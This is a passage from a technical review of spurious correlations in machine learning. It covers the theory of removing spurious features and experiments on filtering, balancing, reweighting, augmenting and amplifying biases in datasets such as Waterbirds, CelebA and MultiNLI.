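Test set A is Khani and Liang's, and test set B is made up but follows the same formulas. Removing $s$ reduces the total squared error on A from about 1.89 to 1, but increases it on B from about 0.89 to 2. The values of $s$ and $y$ are the same in all three sets, so balance between them can't explain the difference.

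These corollaries prove that removing a spurious feature can raise error, using test sets built for the purpose. They don't estimate how often this happens in practice, and they don't show that balancing is useless.

### Removing one of two spurious features

Most datasets have several spurious features, and a developer may know about only one. Khani and Liang give an example with two spurious features, in which removing the known one makes the model rely more on the other. Let $\theta^{*}=[2,2,2]$, with $s_1=z_1-3z_2$ and $s_2=z_1-3z_3$. The only training example is $z=[1,0,0]$, where $s_1=s_2=1$ and $y=2$.

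In this example, the first input and the two spurious features are interchangeable, and their weights must add up to 2. The sum of squared weights is smallest when the three weights are equal, so each is $2/3$. Removing $s_2$ leaves the same total split between two inputs, so the weight on $s_1$ rises from $2/3$ to 1.

| Available to the model | Weight on $s_1$ | Behaves as if it had learned |
|---|---|---|
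| $z$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 2/3 | [2, −2, −2] |
| $z$ and $s_1$ | 1 | [2, −3, 0] |
| $z$ only | – | [2, 0, 0] |

Deleting $s_2$ brings the third weight closer to its true value of 2, but moves the second further away. Deleting both features would have improved both weights. In general, the weight on feature $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{\theta^{*\top}\Pi\beta_i-\sum_{j\ne i}w_j\,\beta_i^{\top}\Pi\beta_j}{1+\beta_i^{\top}\Pi\beta_i}$$

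where $\beta_i$ holds the weights that define that feature. The sum in the numerator is the share of the work that the other spurious features already do. With two features that the model weights positively and that go together in the training data, deleting one raises the weight on the other. This may be part of the reason why balancing only the colour helped so little in the digit experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, in which a green cross also predicted the label.

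### When someone can change the feature

The comparison so far assumes that $s$ keeps its defined relation to $z$ at test time. An adversary might change $s$, or a new camera might record it differently. Khani and Liang therefore define a robust error, the average error when $s$ takes the worst possible value for each example. The full model never has lower robust error than the core model.

The proof sets $s$ to $\beta^{*\top}\Pi z$, which makes the full model's prediction identical to the core model's. The full model's error at the worst value of $s$ is therefore at least as large as the core model's error, which does not depend on $s$.

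In the two-input case with $\alpha=2$, the test example $z=[1,1]$ has a target of 4 and $s=3$. The full model correctly predicts 4, while the core model predicts 2. The full model's prediction falls to 2 if $s$ is changed to 1, and to 0 if $s$ is changed to −1. A model can therefore be perfect on ordinary data and still do very badly when a single feature is altered.

### Robust self-training

Khani and Liang also describe a way to keep the full model's predictions without its dependence on $s$. They adapt robust self-training, an existing method for protecting models against small adversarial changes to their inputs. It needs unlabelled examples, and works as follows:

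1. Train the full model on the labelled examples, with $s$ available.
2. Use it to predict the targets of the unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model, which receives only $z$, on the true labels and these predictions together.

In the two-input case, suppose $z=[0,1]$ is an unlabelled example. The full model predicts $\alpha$ for it. A model without access to $s$ must then output 2 for $[1,0]$ and $\alpha$ for $[0,1]$, so it learns $[2,\alpha]$. With more than $d$ independent unlabelled examples, the new model's weights are always

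$$\Pi\theta^{*}+w(I-\Pi)\beta^{*}$$

and its predictions match those of the full model on ordinary data. This works because $s$ is itself a function of $z$, so the new model can reconstruct its contribution. Tampering with $s$ no longer has any effect.

The new model also repeats the full model's mistakes. With $\alpha=5$ it learns $[2,5]$, which is worse than the core model's $[2,0]$. The method removes a separate input that someone could alter, but keeps the assumption about unfamiliar data that the input introduced. The method is worth using only if that assumption is good where the model will be deployed.

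Later theory also suggests caution in choosing unlabelled data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a strong pretrained model, the student, that learns from the predictions of a weaker one, the teacher. Unlike in robust self-training, the student keeps access to the spurious feature. In the paper's linear model, the student always outperforms the teacher, given enough unlabelled examples, if bias-conflicting examples make up the same share of the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data. If the shares differ, the student's advantage shrinks with the square of the difference and can disappear even with unlimited data. Balancing only the unlabelled set could therefore reduce this advantage.

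### What the proofs leave out

Khani and Liang's theorems cover deleting $s$ while everything that determines $s$ stays in the input. In the animal photos, this means deleting the background tag but leaving the background visible. Suppose the first input is the animal's shape, the second is the ground, the target depends only on shape, and the tag copies the ground. After training on a single photo, $z=[1,1]$, the full model effectively has weights $[1/3,2/3]$ on shape and ground. Deleting the tag changes the weights to $[1/2,1/2]$, which is better, but the model still relies on the ground. Deleting the ground as well leaves only shape, and the model learns the correct weight of 1. The theorems are therefore weak evidence against masking backgrounds, although masking can cause the other kinds of damage.

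The result also depends on having too few training examples to cover every direction. Once the examples do cover every direction, both models predict perfectly, so removing $s$ doesn't change ordinary error. But the full model can still put weight on $s$, so it remains vulnerable to tampering.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), Bombari and Mondelli study noisy linear regression in which the core feature doesn't fully determine the spurious one. They measure reliance on a background by replacing the object in front of it, say a boat with a truck, and checking how far the prediction still follows the original label. With more examples than inputs and no penalty on large weights, this reliance is zero on average. Adding a penalty often reduces error on new data from the same distribution, but it also introduces reliance on the background. They prove that, given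 enough data and uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on in-distribution data will therefore choose a model that uses the background.

They also show that a very wide network with a fixed random first layer behaves like linear regression with such a penalty, even if the developer sets none. This supports the idea that training large models tends to produce small-norm solutions that use spurious features. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) makes a similar argument about classifiers by constructing a low-norm one that gives the core feature no weight and, like the toy model of Idrissi and colleagues, memorises the bias-conflicting examples.

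Deep networks learn their features as well as the weights on them, so none of these formulas applies to them exactly. The formula for $w$ is limited to linear regression, but Khani and Liang also found that removing a spurious feature reduced accuracy in small neural networks. The training algorithm matters too. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent tends towards the smallest sum of squared weights, while Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models, tends to minimise the largest single weight. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on a synthetic task, a two-layer network uses only one of two informative inputs under gradient descent but both under a simplified version of Adam. Adam also gave better worst-group accuracy than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small batches of examples, on several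 standard datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA.

### When standard training learns the core feature anyway

Removal matters less if standard training will eventually learn the core feature on its own. Theory suggests that this depends largely on how common bias-conflicting examples are. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) analyse very wide networks whose behaviour stays close to a linear model's. They prove that the spurious feature dominates early training if its strength, multiplied by $2q-1$, exceeds the strength of the core feature, where $q$ is the share of bias-aligned examples. When that share is 95%, as in the animal photos, a spurious feature 1.12 times as strong as the core feature is enough. At 60%, it would have to be more than five times as strong. Even partial balancing could therefore change which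 feature a network learns first, though the theorem doesn't cover the end of training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze a two-layer network that trains for longer and learns its own features. The label is the exclusive or of two inputs, and a third input equals the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The weights on this third input grow exponentially. Once the network classifies the bias-aligned examples confidently, they contribute little to further updates, and the remaining examples are too rare for the network to learn the exclusive or from them. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if $\lambda$ shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the exclusive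 or if the third input were uninformative, so removing the spurious feature would help a great deal here.

If $\lambda$ stays constant, the outlook is better. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough $\lambda$, several neurons began to learn the exclusive or around step 500, while others kept the spurious feature, and the network came to classify both groups correctly. A simplified analysis of one neuron gives the growth rate of the core feature as

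$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are bias-conflicting and 0.09 when 1% are, so learning takes several times longer on the more biased dataset. A full proof for constant $\lambda$ is still missing. The analysis also assumes fresh examples at every step, so the network cannot memorise the bias-conflicting ones, as it could with a fixed dataset.

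Higher learning rates may also help. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) traces how individual neurons come to rely on colour in networks trained on coloured digits. At a high learning rate, occasional large updates reversed this reliance, presumably because the network had misclassified bias-conflicting examples.

All of these analyses assume that someone has specified which feature is spurious. Finding the stable features automatically, by comparing data from several settings, can be much harder. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) proves that in some cases an exhaustive search can identify a single stable feature from a modest amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can. The proof relies on an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a related search problem. If the assumption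 holds, collecting more data from the same settings will not always make removal feasible.

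## Experiments that take the bias out of the training data

Experiments can show how often removing a bias makes a model worse, and some also show why. The model may have had too few examples left to learn from, lost information it needed, or switched to another shortcut. More data would make up for lost examples, but not for information the inputs no longer contain.

### Deleting the feature

Khani and Liang tested their theory on three datasets. In Double-MNIST, a model has to name the left of two handwritten digits, and the digit on the right matches it in 90% of the pairs. In CelebA, the model has to decide whether the person in a portrait is wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether they are wearing earrings. The third dataset consists of Wikipedia comments that human raters labelled as toxic or not, and the spurious features are 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese".

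For the images, Khani and Liang removed a tag and left the pictures unchanged, as in their theory. One model received each picture plus a tag giving the digit on the right or whether earrings were present. The other received only the picture, in which that digit or the earrings were still visible. For the comments, they replaced the identity terms with a placeholder. The image models were small neural networks trained on 1,000 labelled examples, and the comment classifier was a logistic regression trained on 500.

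The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 runs. The last column is for robust self-training, in which a model without the feature also learns from the full model's predictions on unlabelled examples.

| Test group | Share of data | With the feature | Without it | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Digits match | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
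| Digits differ | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 |
| CelebA, all | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Comments, all | 100 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

Removing the feature lowered overall accuracy by about one point on each dataset but raised worst-group accuracy by 10.7 points on Double-MNIST and 25.8 on CelebA. The better model therefore depends on the test data. On Double-MNIST, the model without the tag is more accurate if the digits match in fewer than about 86% of test pairs. On a CelebA test set with equal numbers from all four groups, it would score 77.6%, compared with 73.3% for the model with the tag.

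The small loss on Double-MNIST came from a shortage of data. The left digit determines the answer, so a model that recognizes digits well doesn't need the tag. But 1,000 examples were too few for a model to learn to recognize digits reliably, and the tag was a useful hint for most pairs. The gap between the two models narrowed as Khani and Liang added training examples, which is what their theory predicts.

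Replacing identity terms in the comments with a placeholder lowered accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" by 40 points and raised it on non-toxic ones by 19. Khani and Liang note that some comments are toxic with one identity term but not with another, so the placeholder removes information needed to classify them. Faulty labels also contributed to the drop, since raters had marked "username is gay" as toxic. The classifier did treat the terms more evenly afterwards. The largest gap in accuracy between two terms fell from 70.1 points to 28.4 among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 among non-toxic ones.

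Self-training restored most of the lost average accuracy on the images. On Double-MNIST, it also brought back many of the full model's mistakes, as the theory predicts, and lost about 70% of the improvement on pairs that differ. On CelebA, it kept nearly all of the improvement for people wearing only earrings, which the theory doesn't explain.

Khani and Liang also tested whether removing one shortcut makes a model rely more on another. They gave a CelebA model tags for both earrings and hair colour, then removed the hair colour tag. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 83.9% to 83.5%, but accuracy with the earrings tag set to its least helpful value fell from 68.5% to 66.7%, and accuracy on people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The model had come to rely slightly more on earrings, which matches their proof about two spurious features.

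These results date from 2020, and the networks were tiny by current standards. Most later experiments start from a large pretrained network and remove or reweight examples instead of features.

### Dropping the easy examples

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a widely used filter for easy examples called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Unlike the filter behind HellaSwag, it doesn't generate new wrong answers or retrain a large model in every round. It works as follows:

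1. Fine-tune a language model on a small random sample of the data, then set that sample aside.
2. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
3. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
4. Score each example by how often the classifiers got it right when it was not in their training part.
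5. Drop the highest-scoring examples, provided their scores are above a threshold, and repeat from step 3 until few examples pass the threshold or the dataset reaches a target size.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, first tested their filtering algorithm, AFLite, on artificial data with a known bias. They arranged points in concentric circles, which no linear classifier can separate, and gave 75% of the points an extra feature that revealed their class. After AFLite removed most of the points with this feature, the linear classifier failed again, but a more flexible one could still learn the circles.

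They then filtered SNLI from 550,000 sentence pairs to 182,000 and trained RoBERTa-large, one of the strongest language models of the time, on the result. They also trained it on a random subset of the same size to separate the effect of filtering from that of having less data. Several of the tests came from HANS, a set of pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. For example, "the judge thanked the witness" does not imply "the witness thanked the judge".

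| Test (accuracy in per cent) | All of SNLI | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, shared word sequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, shared phrase | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| World knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Noisy text | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

On the first HANS test, training on a random third of the data lowered the score by 32 points compared with training on all of it. The filtered set was just as small but did better than the full set, so removing easy examples more than made up for the lost data. However, HANS results varied a lot between training runs. The filtered set also beat the full set on world knowledge, but the random third did better still, so that gain can't be attributed to filtering. On a test of sentence structure, the filtered set scored 69.9%, below the full set's 72.6%.

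Le Bras and colleagues also report that accuracy on SNLI drops from 92% to 62% after filtering. They filtered the test set as well as the training set, so the drop does not measure damage to the model.

Dataset cartography, another method from 2020, selects examples by how a model's predictions change during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, train a model on the full dataset and record, after each pass $e$ through the data, the probability $p_e$ that it gives to an example's correct label. After $E$ passes, they calculate the mean and standard deviation of these probabilities:

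$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e,\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat\mu)^2}$$

Examples with a high mean and low deviation are easy for the model. Those with a low mean and low deviation are hard, and are often mislabeled. Those with a high deviation are ambiguous, because the model's predictions for them keep changing during training. Swayamdipta and colleagues then train a new model on only one of these kinds.

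Their results for WinoGrande, a task of filling a gap in a sentence with one of two nouns, include a comparison with AFLite. The out-of-distribution test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older, independent set of similar puzzles.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest mean | 69.4% | 83.9% |
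| Third chosen by AFLite | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| Hardest third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Dropping two thirds of the data at random lowered in-distribution accuracy by 6.4 points, but keeping the most ambiguous third lowered it by only one point and raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 1.6. The pattern was similar for natural language inference. Training on the ambiguous third of SNLI instead of the full dataset raised accuracy from 61.8% to 63.5% on an out-of-distribution test and from 92.0% to 92.2% on SNLI itself. With MultiNLI, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 66.9% out of distribution and fell by 0.1 points on matched test data.

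Easy examples were necessary, though. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous examples, less than a quarter of the data, it did no better than always giving the most common answer. Replacing some of these examples with easy ones fixed this without enlarging the set, so the number of examples was not the problem. The replacement improved in-distribution accuracy but reduced accuracy on the out-of-distribution test.

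Both methods assume that easy examples are the biased ones, but a photo can also be easy because it shows the animal clearly. The experiments didn't measure worst-group accuracy, so they don't show whether the filters removed a particular bias. Later studies of image and text classifiers test this directly.

### Balancing the groups

If every example has a group label, developers can balance a dataset without guessing which group each example belongs to. Fazla and Hashemi compare several ways to balance the data on four image datasets: Waterbirds; a set of coloured digits in which colour matches the class 99.5% of the time; and MetaShift and UrbanCars, two sets of photos with misleading backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

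| Dataset | All data, classes balanced | All data, groups balanced | Random tenth | Tenth with groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 (98.0) | 90.0 (98.2) | 62.2 (96.7) | 92.7 (93.7) |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 (76.0) | 81.5 (91.8) | 1.8 (24.8) | 71.7 (87.6) |
| MetaShift | 73.2 (87.3) | 75.7 (88.5) | 66.0 (81.8) | 70.1 (81.1) |
| UrbanCars | 66.0 (83.3) | 74.5 (87.2) | 51.1 (76.1) | 84.0 (86.6) |

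Balancing the groups while keeping all the data improved both measures on all four datasets. Dropping data had mixed effects. On MetaShift, training on a balanced tenth of the data gave higher worst-group accuracy than training on a random tenth, but lower than training on the full, unbalanced set, so losing data hurt more than balancing helped. On UrbanCars, the balanced tenth gave the highest worst-group accuracy of the four training sets.

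On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell most when the model lost both training photos and the background cue. Training on a random tenth of the photos lowered it by only 1.3 points, because the background still predicted the bird type most of the time. Balancing the full set did not lower it, because there were enough photos to learn what the birds look like. Doing both lowered it by 4.3 points, probably because the model could no longer rely on the background and had too few photos to learn the birds well.

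In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared random and group-balanced subsets of ten datasets, each subset containing 40% of the data. Where a group was too small, they balanced as far as its size allowed. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy on seven datasets, with an increase from 58.2% to 83.3% on Waterbirds. It lowered worst-group accuracy on the other three, including the only two text datasets. One of these was MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is a negation word and accuracy on the worst group fell from 60.5% to 57.6%. The random and balanced subsets were the same size, so a smaller training set can't explain the decline.

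### Retraining only the last layer

A deep network turns an input into a list of features, and its last layer adds these up with different weights to choose a label. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, in which developers train the whole network on the biased data, freeze the earlier layers, and fit a new last layer on a small set with groups of equal size. They usually take this set from the validation data, which needs group labels.

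In the results Fazla and Hashemi collect, this method reaches 92.1% worst-group accuracy and 96.7% average accuracy on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy is about the same as that of training on a balanced tenth of the data, and its average accuracy is three points higher. On UrbanCars, the method reaches 77.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 66.0% for ordinary class-balanced training.

The method matters to the dispute over balancing because it learns features from all the biased data and uses balanced data to choose the final weights. The 100 animal photos left after balancing may be too few to learn shape from, but enough to decide how much weight to give a shape feature that the network has already learned from all 1,000. A model trained only on a small balanced set may therefore do badly because it had too little data to learn features, not because it needed the background.

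Retraining the last layer can't help if the network never learned the core feature. That may be why the method reaches only 74.2% on the coloured digits, where balancing the groups throughout training gives 81.5%. The bias there is so strong that learning shapes improves predictions on very few examples. But the two figures come from different experiments, so other differences could also explain the gap.

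Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, also change only the last layer, but without group labels or a balanced set. They start from the same preference for small weights that drives Khani and Liang's proofs. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so a penalty on large weights favours it. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features in direction $k$, and $v_k$ is the weight the classifier would need if all directions had equal variance, then the penalty is

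$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A model therefore needs only small weights to rely on a direction with high variance. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the features so that every direction has a variance of one and no two are correlated. It deletes no examples and, in principle, no information.

Holstege and colleagues prove that this works in an artificial setting with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noisy ones. In their settings, the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. The formula then gives the core feature about 46 times as much influence as the spurious one after whitening, no matter how large the spurious feature's scale was beforehand.

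On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this may be because negation words are not among the high-variance features, and because a model may need them to classify the sentence pairs. Adding whitening to deep feature reweighting helped further on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two. Whitening assumes that high-variance features are spurious, and will presumably do harm where they are core features.

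### Adding counterexamples

The usual way to add counterexamples to text data is counterfactual editing, which changes a few words in an example so that its label changes. The unchanged words then occur with both labels. People edited the early datasets of this kind, but language models can now do the editing.

*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break each text into short subject-verb-object statements. It treats words that most of several classifiers rely on as important for the label, and words that only a minority rely on as possibly spurious. The language model then rewrites the statements that contain important words so that the label changes, keeps those that contain possibly spurious words, and turns the result back into text. This changes more of the text than ordinary counterfactual editing does.

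The vote is necessary because classifiers rely on different words. When Jin and colleagues listed the five most important words for each of four models on IMDB film reviews, fewer than 10% were common to all four. Counterexamples designed for one model may therefore miss the shortcuts of another.

The gains can be large. BERT, trained on ordinary IMDB reviews, scored 52.3% on reviews that people had edited to reverse the verdict, which is close to guessing. Adding automatic minimal edits to its training data raised the score to 86.1%, and adding CoBA's examples instead raised it to 87.2%. On edited SNLI pairs, both methods raised accuracy from 70.2% to just under 76%. CoBA also raised BERT's accuracy on ordinary test data, from 91.5% to 95.4% on IMDB and from 86.2% to 90.1% on SNLI.

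Breaking a bias accounts for only part of these gains. The edited test reviews resemble the edited training examples, so a model might do well on them partly because it was trained on similar text. On ordinary SNLI, AugGPT, which adds varied text without trying to break spurious correlations, raised BERT's accuracy to 90.3%, slightly more than CoBA did.

Jin and colleagues also tested models trained on IMDB on reviews from other sources. CoBA again did only slightly better than AugGPT, scoring 83.2 against 83.0 on one set and 74.0 against 71.6 on another. These scores are hard to interpret and may not show how well the models judged sentiment. They are AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks examples, rather than accuracy, and Jin and colleagues took one of the comparison scores from a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar text.

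Minimal edits can create new shortcuts. One SNLI premise describes a woman talking on a phone by the sea, with the hypothesis "She talks to her boyfriend about plans that night." A human editor turned this neutral pair into a contradiction by writing "He has a conversation on her phone outdoors." Only the pronoun contradicts the premise. If many editors did this, a model could learn that a change of gender means contradiction. Jin and colleagues also warn that minimal edits lack variety, which can lead to overfitting. They acknowledge that their own method, which uses a language model to simplify the text, could also introduce new spurious patterns. They did not check in detail how accurately the model rewrote the texts.

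### Choosing a small subset without group labels

Developers often want to save computing time by training on a small subset of a dataset, called a coreset. Most methods for choosing a coreset favour difficult examples. Bias-conflicting examples tend to be difficult, so these methods might also reduce bias. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this with five measures of difficulty and five ways of selecting examples.

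The bias of a subset is measured here as the frequency of a spurious feature in one class divided by its frequency overall, so a value of 1 means no bias. An example counts as harder the further a trained network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. In a version of UrbanCars that pairs cars with misleading objects, the bias was 1.92 in a random tenth of the data, 2.0 in the easiest tenth and 1.54 in the hardest tenth.

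Less biased subsets did not always produce more robust models. With 40% of the data, choosing the hardest examples instead of a random subset raised worst-group accuracy from 58.2% to 74.6% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 58.9% to 38.3% on CelebA. Choosing the easiest examples on CelebA raised it to 79.0%, higher even than balancing the groups did. These results suggest that the 2020 gains from difficult and ambiguous examples are less general than they seemed.

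Among very small subsets, those made up of the hardest examples often gave poor results even though they were the least biased. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars with the same number of examples from each group and varied only which examples they took. Worst-group accuracy with the hardest examples from each group was similar to or lower than with random or easy ones. Since the subsets had the same amount of data and the same bias, the cause must be the examples themselves. The hardest examples in a dataset include mislabelled and very unusual ones. Leaving out the hardest 3% improved worst-group accuracy in several of the smallest subsets, although it made them more biased.

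Fazla and Hashemi's method, from June 2026, is meant to distinguish an unusual background from an unusual bird. It first trains a network that concentrates on whatever is easiest to learn, usually the background, and then trains a second network to learn what the first one missed. It scores each photo by its average loss in each network over training, which takes little compute and gives an estimate of how far the network has to memorise the photo. The method first selects photos whose background does not indicate the label. It fills the remaining places with ordinary photos, either those with the clearest birds or, for small subsets, a range from clear to difficult.

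Leaving out photos with an easy background and a difficult bird follows work that Varun Mulchandani and Jung-Eun Kim presented at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference. As Fazla and Hashemi describe it, even a few such examples can make a model rely mainly on the spurious feature. If so, pruning a small part of the bias-aligned data could give much of the benefit of balancing the dataset.

Fazla and Hashemi's method, using a tenth of the data and no group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds, 83.4% on the coloured digits, 79.4% on MetaShift and 84.3% on UrbanCars. All four figures are higher than those from balancing the groups in the full dataset. But average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% with all the data to 92.8%. A balanced tenth chosen at random had almost the same average, so the loss seems to come from combining a small dataset with a weaker background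 cue, not from the scoring method.

### Deleting examples after training

All of these methods change the data before the final model, or at least its last layer, is trained on it. But a developer may discover a spurious feature only after training, and the feature may be very rare. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or random noise, to a few training images of one class. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the network's probability for that class rose by more than a tenth. With the strongest noise pattern, this happened significantly more often when just one to three of at least 50,000 training images had contained the pattern.

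The same can happen with natural photos. Yang and colleagues removed all photos with a certain setting, such as autumn, from a training set of everyday objects, then put back ten that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for the kind shown in those ten photos. In the experiments with added patterns, accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

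Retraining from scratch without the marked images would prevent the network from learning the pattern from them, but this takes a lot of compute for a large model. Yang and colleagues tried two less compute-intensive ways of deleting examples from a trained network, incremental retraining and an estimate of the examples' influence on its weights, and found neither effective. They had more success changing the training itself, by penalizing large weights or adding random noise to the inputs. Both changes weakened the association with little loss of accuracy, but neither removed it completely.

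## Experiments that put more bias into the training data

Balancing and filtering weaken a dataset bias before training starts. Reif and Schwartz propose strengthening it instead, in training sets meant only for evaluating models. They accept the argument that datasets can't be fully balanced, so they expect subtle biases to survive any filter. If a model trained on filtered data does well, it may have learned to ignore those biases or may be using them, and we can't tell which from its score.

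One approach is to train only on bias-aligned examples and test only on bias-conflicting ones, which makes the bias so strong that its effect is easy to measure. A high score is then evidence that a model has learned something more general, so researchers could use such a test to identify methods that overcome bias.

Training on the amplified sets made models worse, as Reif and Schwartz expected. They intend these sets to be used alongside a dataset's ordinary training and test sets, not to guide the collection of new data. The test needs no new annotation, so it can make old datasets difficult again, such as MultiNLI, on which models outscore people.

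### Three ways to find bias-conflicting examples

These experiments require identifying which examples conflict with a bias, but nobody has a full list of the biases in text. Reif and Schwartz try three automatic methods, all of which use RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019.

One method uses training dynamics, as in dataset cartography. It labels examples as bias-conflicting if the model gives their correct labels the lowest probability, averaged over training. For test examples, Reif and Schwartz record the model's predictions after each pass through the training set, without training on the test examples.

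Another method hides part of the input, giving the model only the hypothesis of a sentence pair, or only the first of two questions that may be duplicates. The model can't do the task properly this way, so its correct answers probably depend on a regularity such as the link between "not" and contradiction. The method treats the examples on which the model does worst as bias-conflicting.

The last method looks for minority labels among similar examples, and works as follows:

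1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-base on the dataset and take the list of numbers with which it represents each example.
2. Group the training examples into ten clusters with similar representations.
3. Find the most common label in each cluster, and count examples with other labels as bias-conflicting.
4. Assign each test example to the cluster of its nearest neighbour in the training set, and apply the same rule.

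For example, if a cluster consisted mostly of entailments whose two sentences share many words, a contradiction in that cluster would count as bias-conflicting. But a fine-tuned model already groups examples by label, so ordinary clustering of SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, left less than 5% of examples with a minority label in their cluster. Reif and Schwartz therefore added a step called DeepCluster, which trains a fresh model to predict provisional clusters instead of labels and then uses its representations to form the final clusters. This raised the minority-label share to 15%.

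The experiments used all three methods on four datasets. MultiNLI and QQP, Quora's duplicate-question dataset, contain well-known biases, while ANLI and WANLI contain fewer. People wrote ANLI's sentence pairs to fool language models. For WANLI, a language model wrote new pairs resembling difficult ones in MultiNLI, and crowd workers revised and labelled them. The amplified training sets kept 79% to 87% of the original examples. On ANLI and WANLI, the clustering method removed only the examples with the rarest label in each cluster, because removing those with any minority label would have taken out more than 40% of the data.

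### What amplification did to accuracy

Reif and Schwartz then fine-tuned two larger models, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large. The table shows RoBERTa-large's percentage accuracy, first after training on the full set and then after training on the amplified set. The last three columns are for the bias-conflicting test examples that each method chose.

| Dataset | Ordinary test | Training dynamics | Partial input | Minority labels |
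|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 90.4 → 88.4 | 59.9 → 51.7 | 79.7 → 68.2 | 71.9 → 50.5 |
| QQP | 92.0 → 88.3 | 59.4 → 49.0 | 78.6 → 60.3 | 73.5 → 31.3 |
| WANLI | 76.2 → 74.9 | 19.7 → 13.7 | 59.5 → 43.5 | 60.2 → 25.8 |
| ANLI | 55.4 → 51.2 | 14.8 → 5.8 | 34.9 → 16.0 | 44.3 → 12.3 |

Averaged over both models and all four datasets, accuracy on bias-conflicting examples fell by 10.1 points with training dynamics, 15.8 with partial inputs and 31.8 with minority labels. Training on a random subset of the same size lowered accuracy by about two points at most, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the drops.

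Accuracy on the ordinary tests fell by only one to four points. Reif and Schwartz conclude that the models could still learn the tasks from amplified data. But most ordinary test examples are bias-aligned, so a model that had learned mainly shortcuts would also do well on them.

Some scores are worse than guessing. On QQP, which has only two labels, accuracy on the minority examples fell to 31.3%. This can happen because removing the minority examples from the QQP or MultiNLI training set leaves only one label in each cluster. A model that learned only which label goes with which cluster would get every training example right and every test example wrong. The model that scored 50.5% on MultiNLI must therefore have learned a good deal more than the cluster labels.

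Tests that other researchers had designed by hand gave similar results. One of them, HANS, consists of sentence pairs that share their words. After training on all of MultiNLI, RoBERTa-large classified 56.5% of the non-entailments in HANS correctly. After training on the set without minority examples, it relied so heavily on shared words that it labeled nearly every pair an entailment. Its accuracy fell to 2.9% on the non-entailments and stayed at 99.8% on the entailments.

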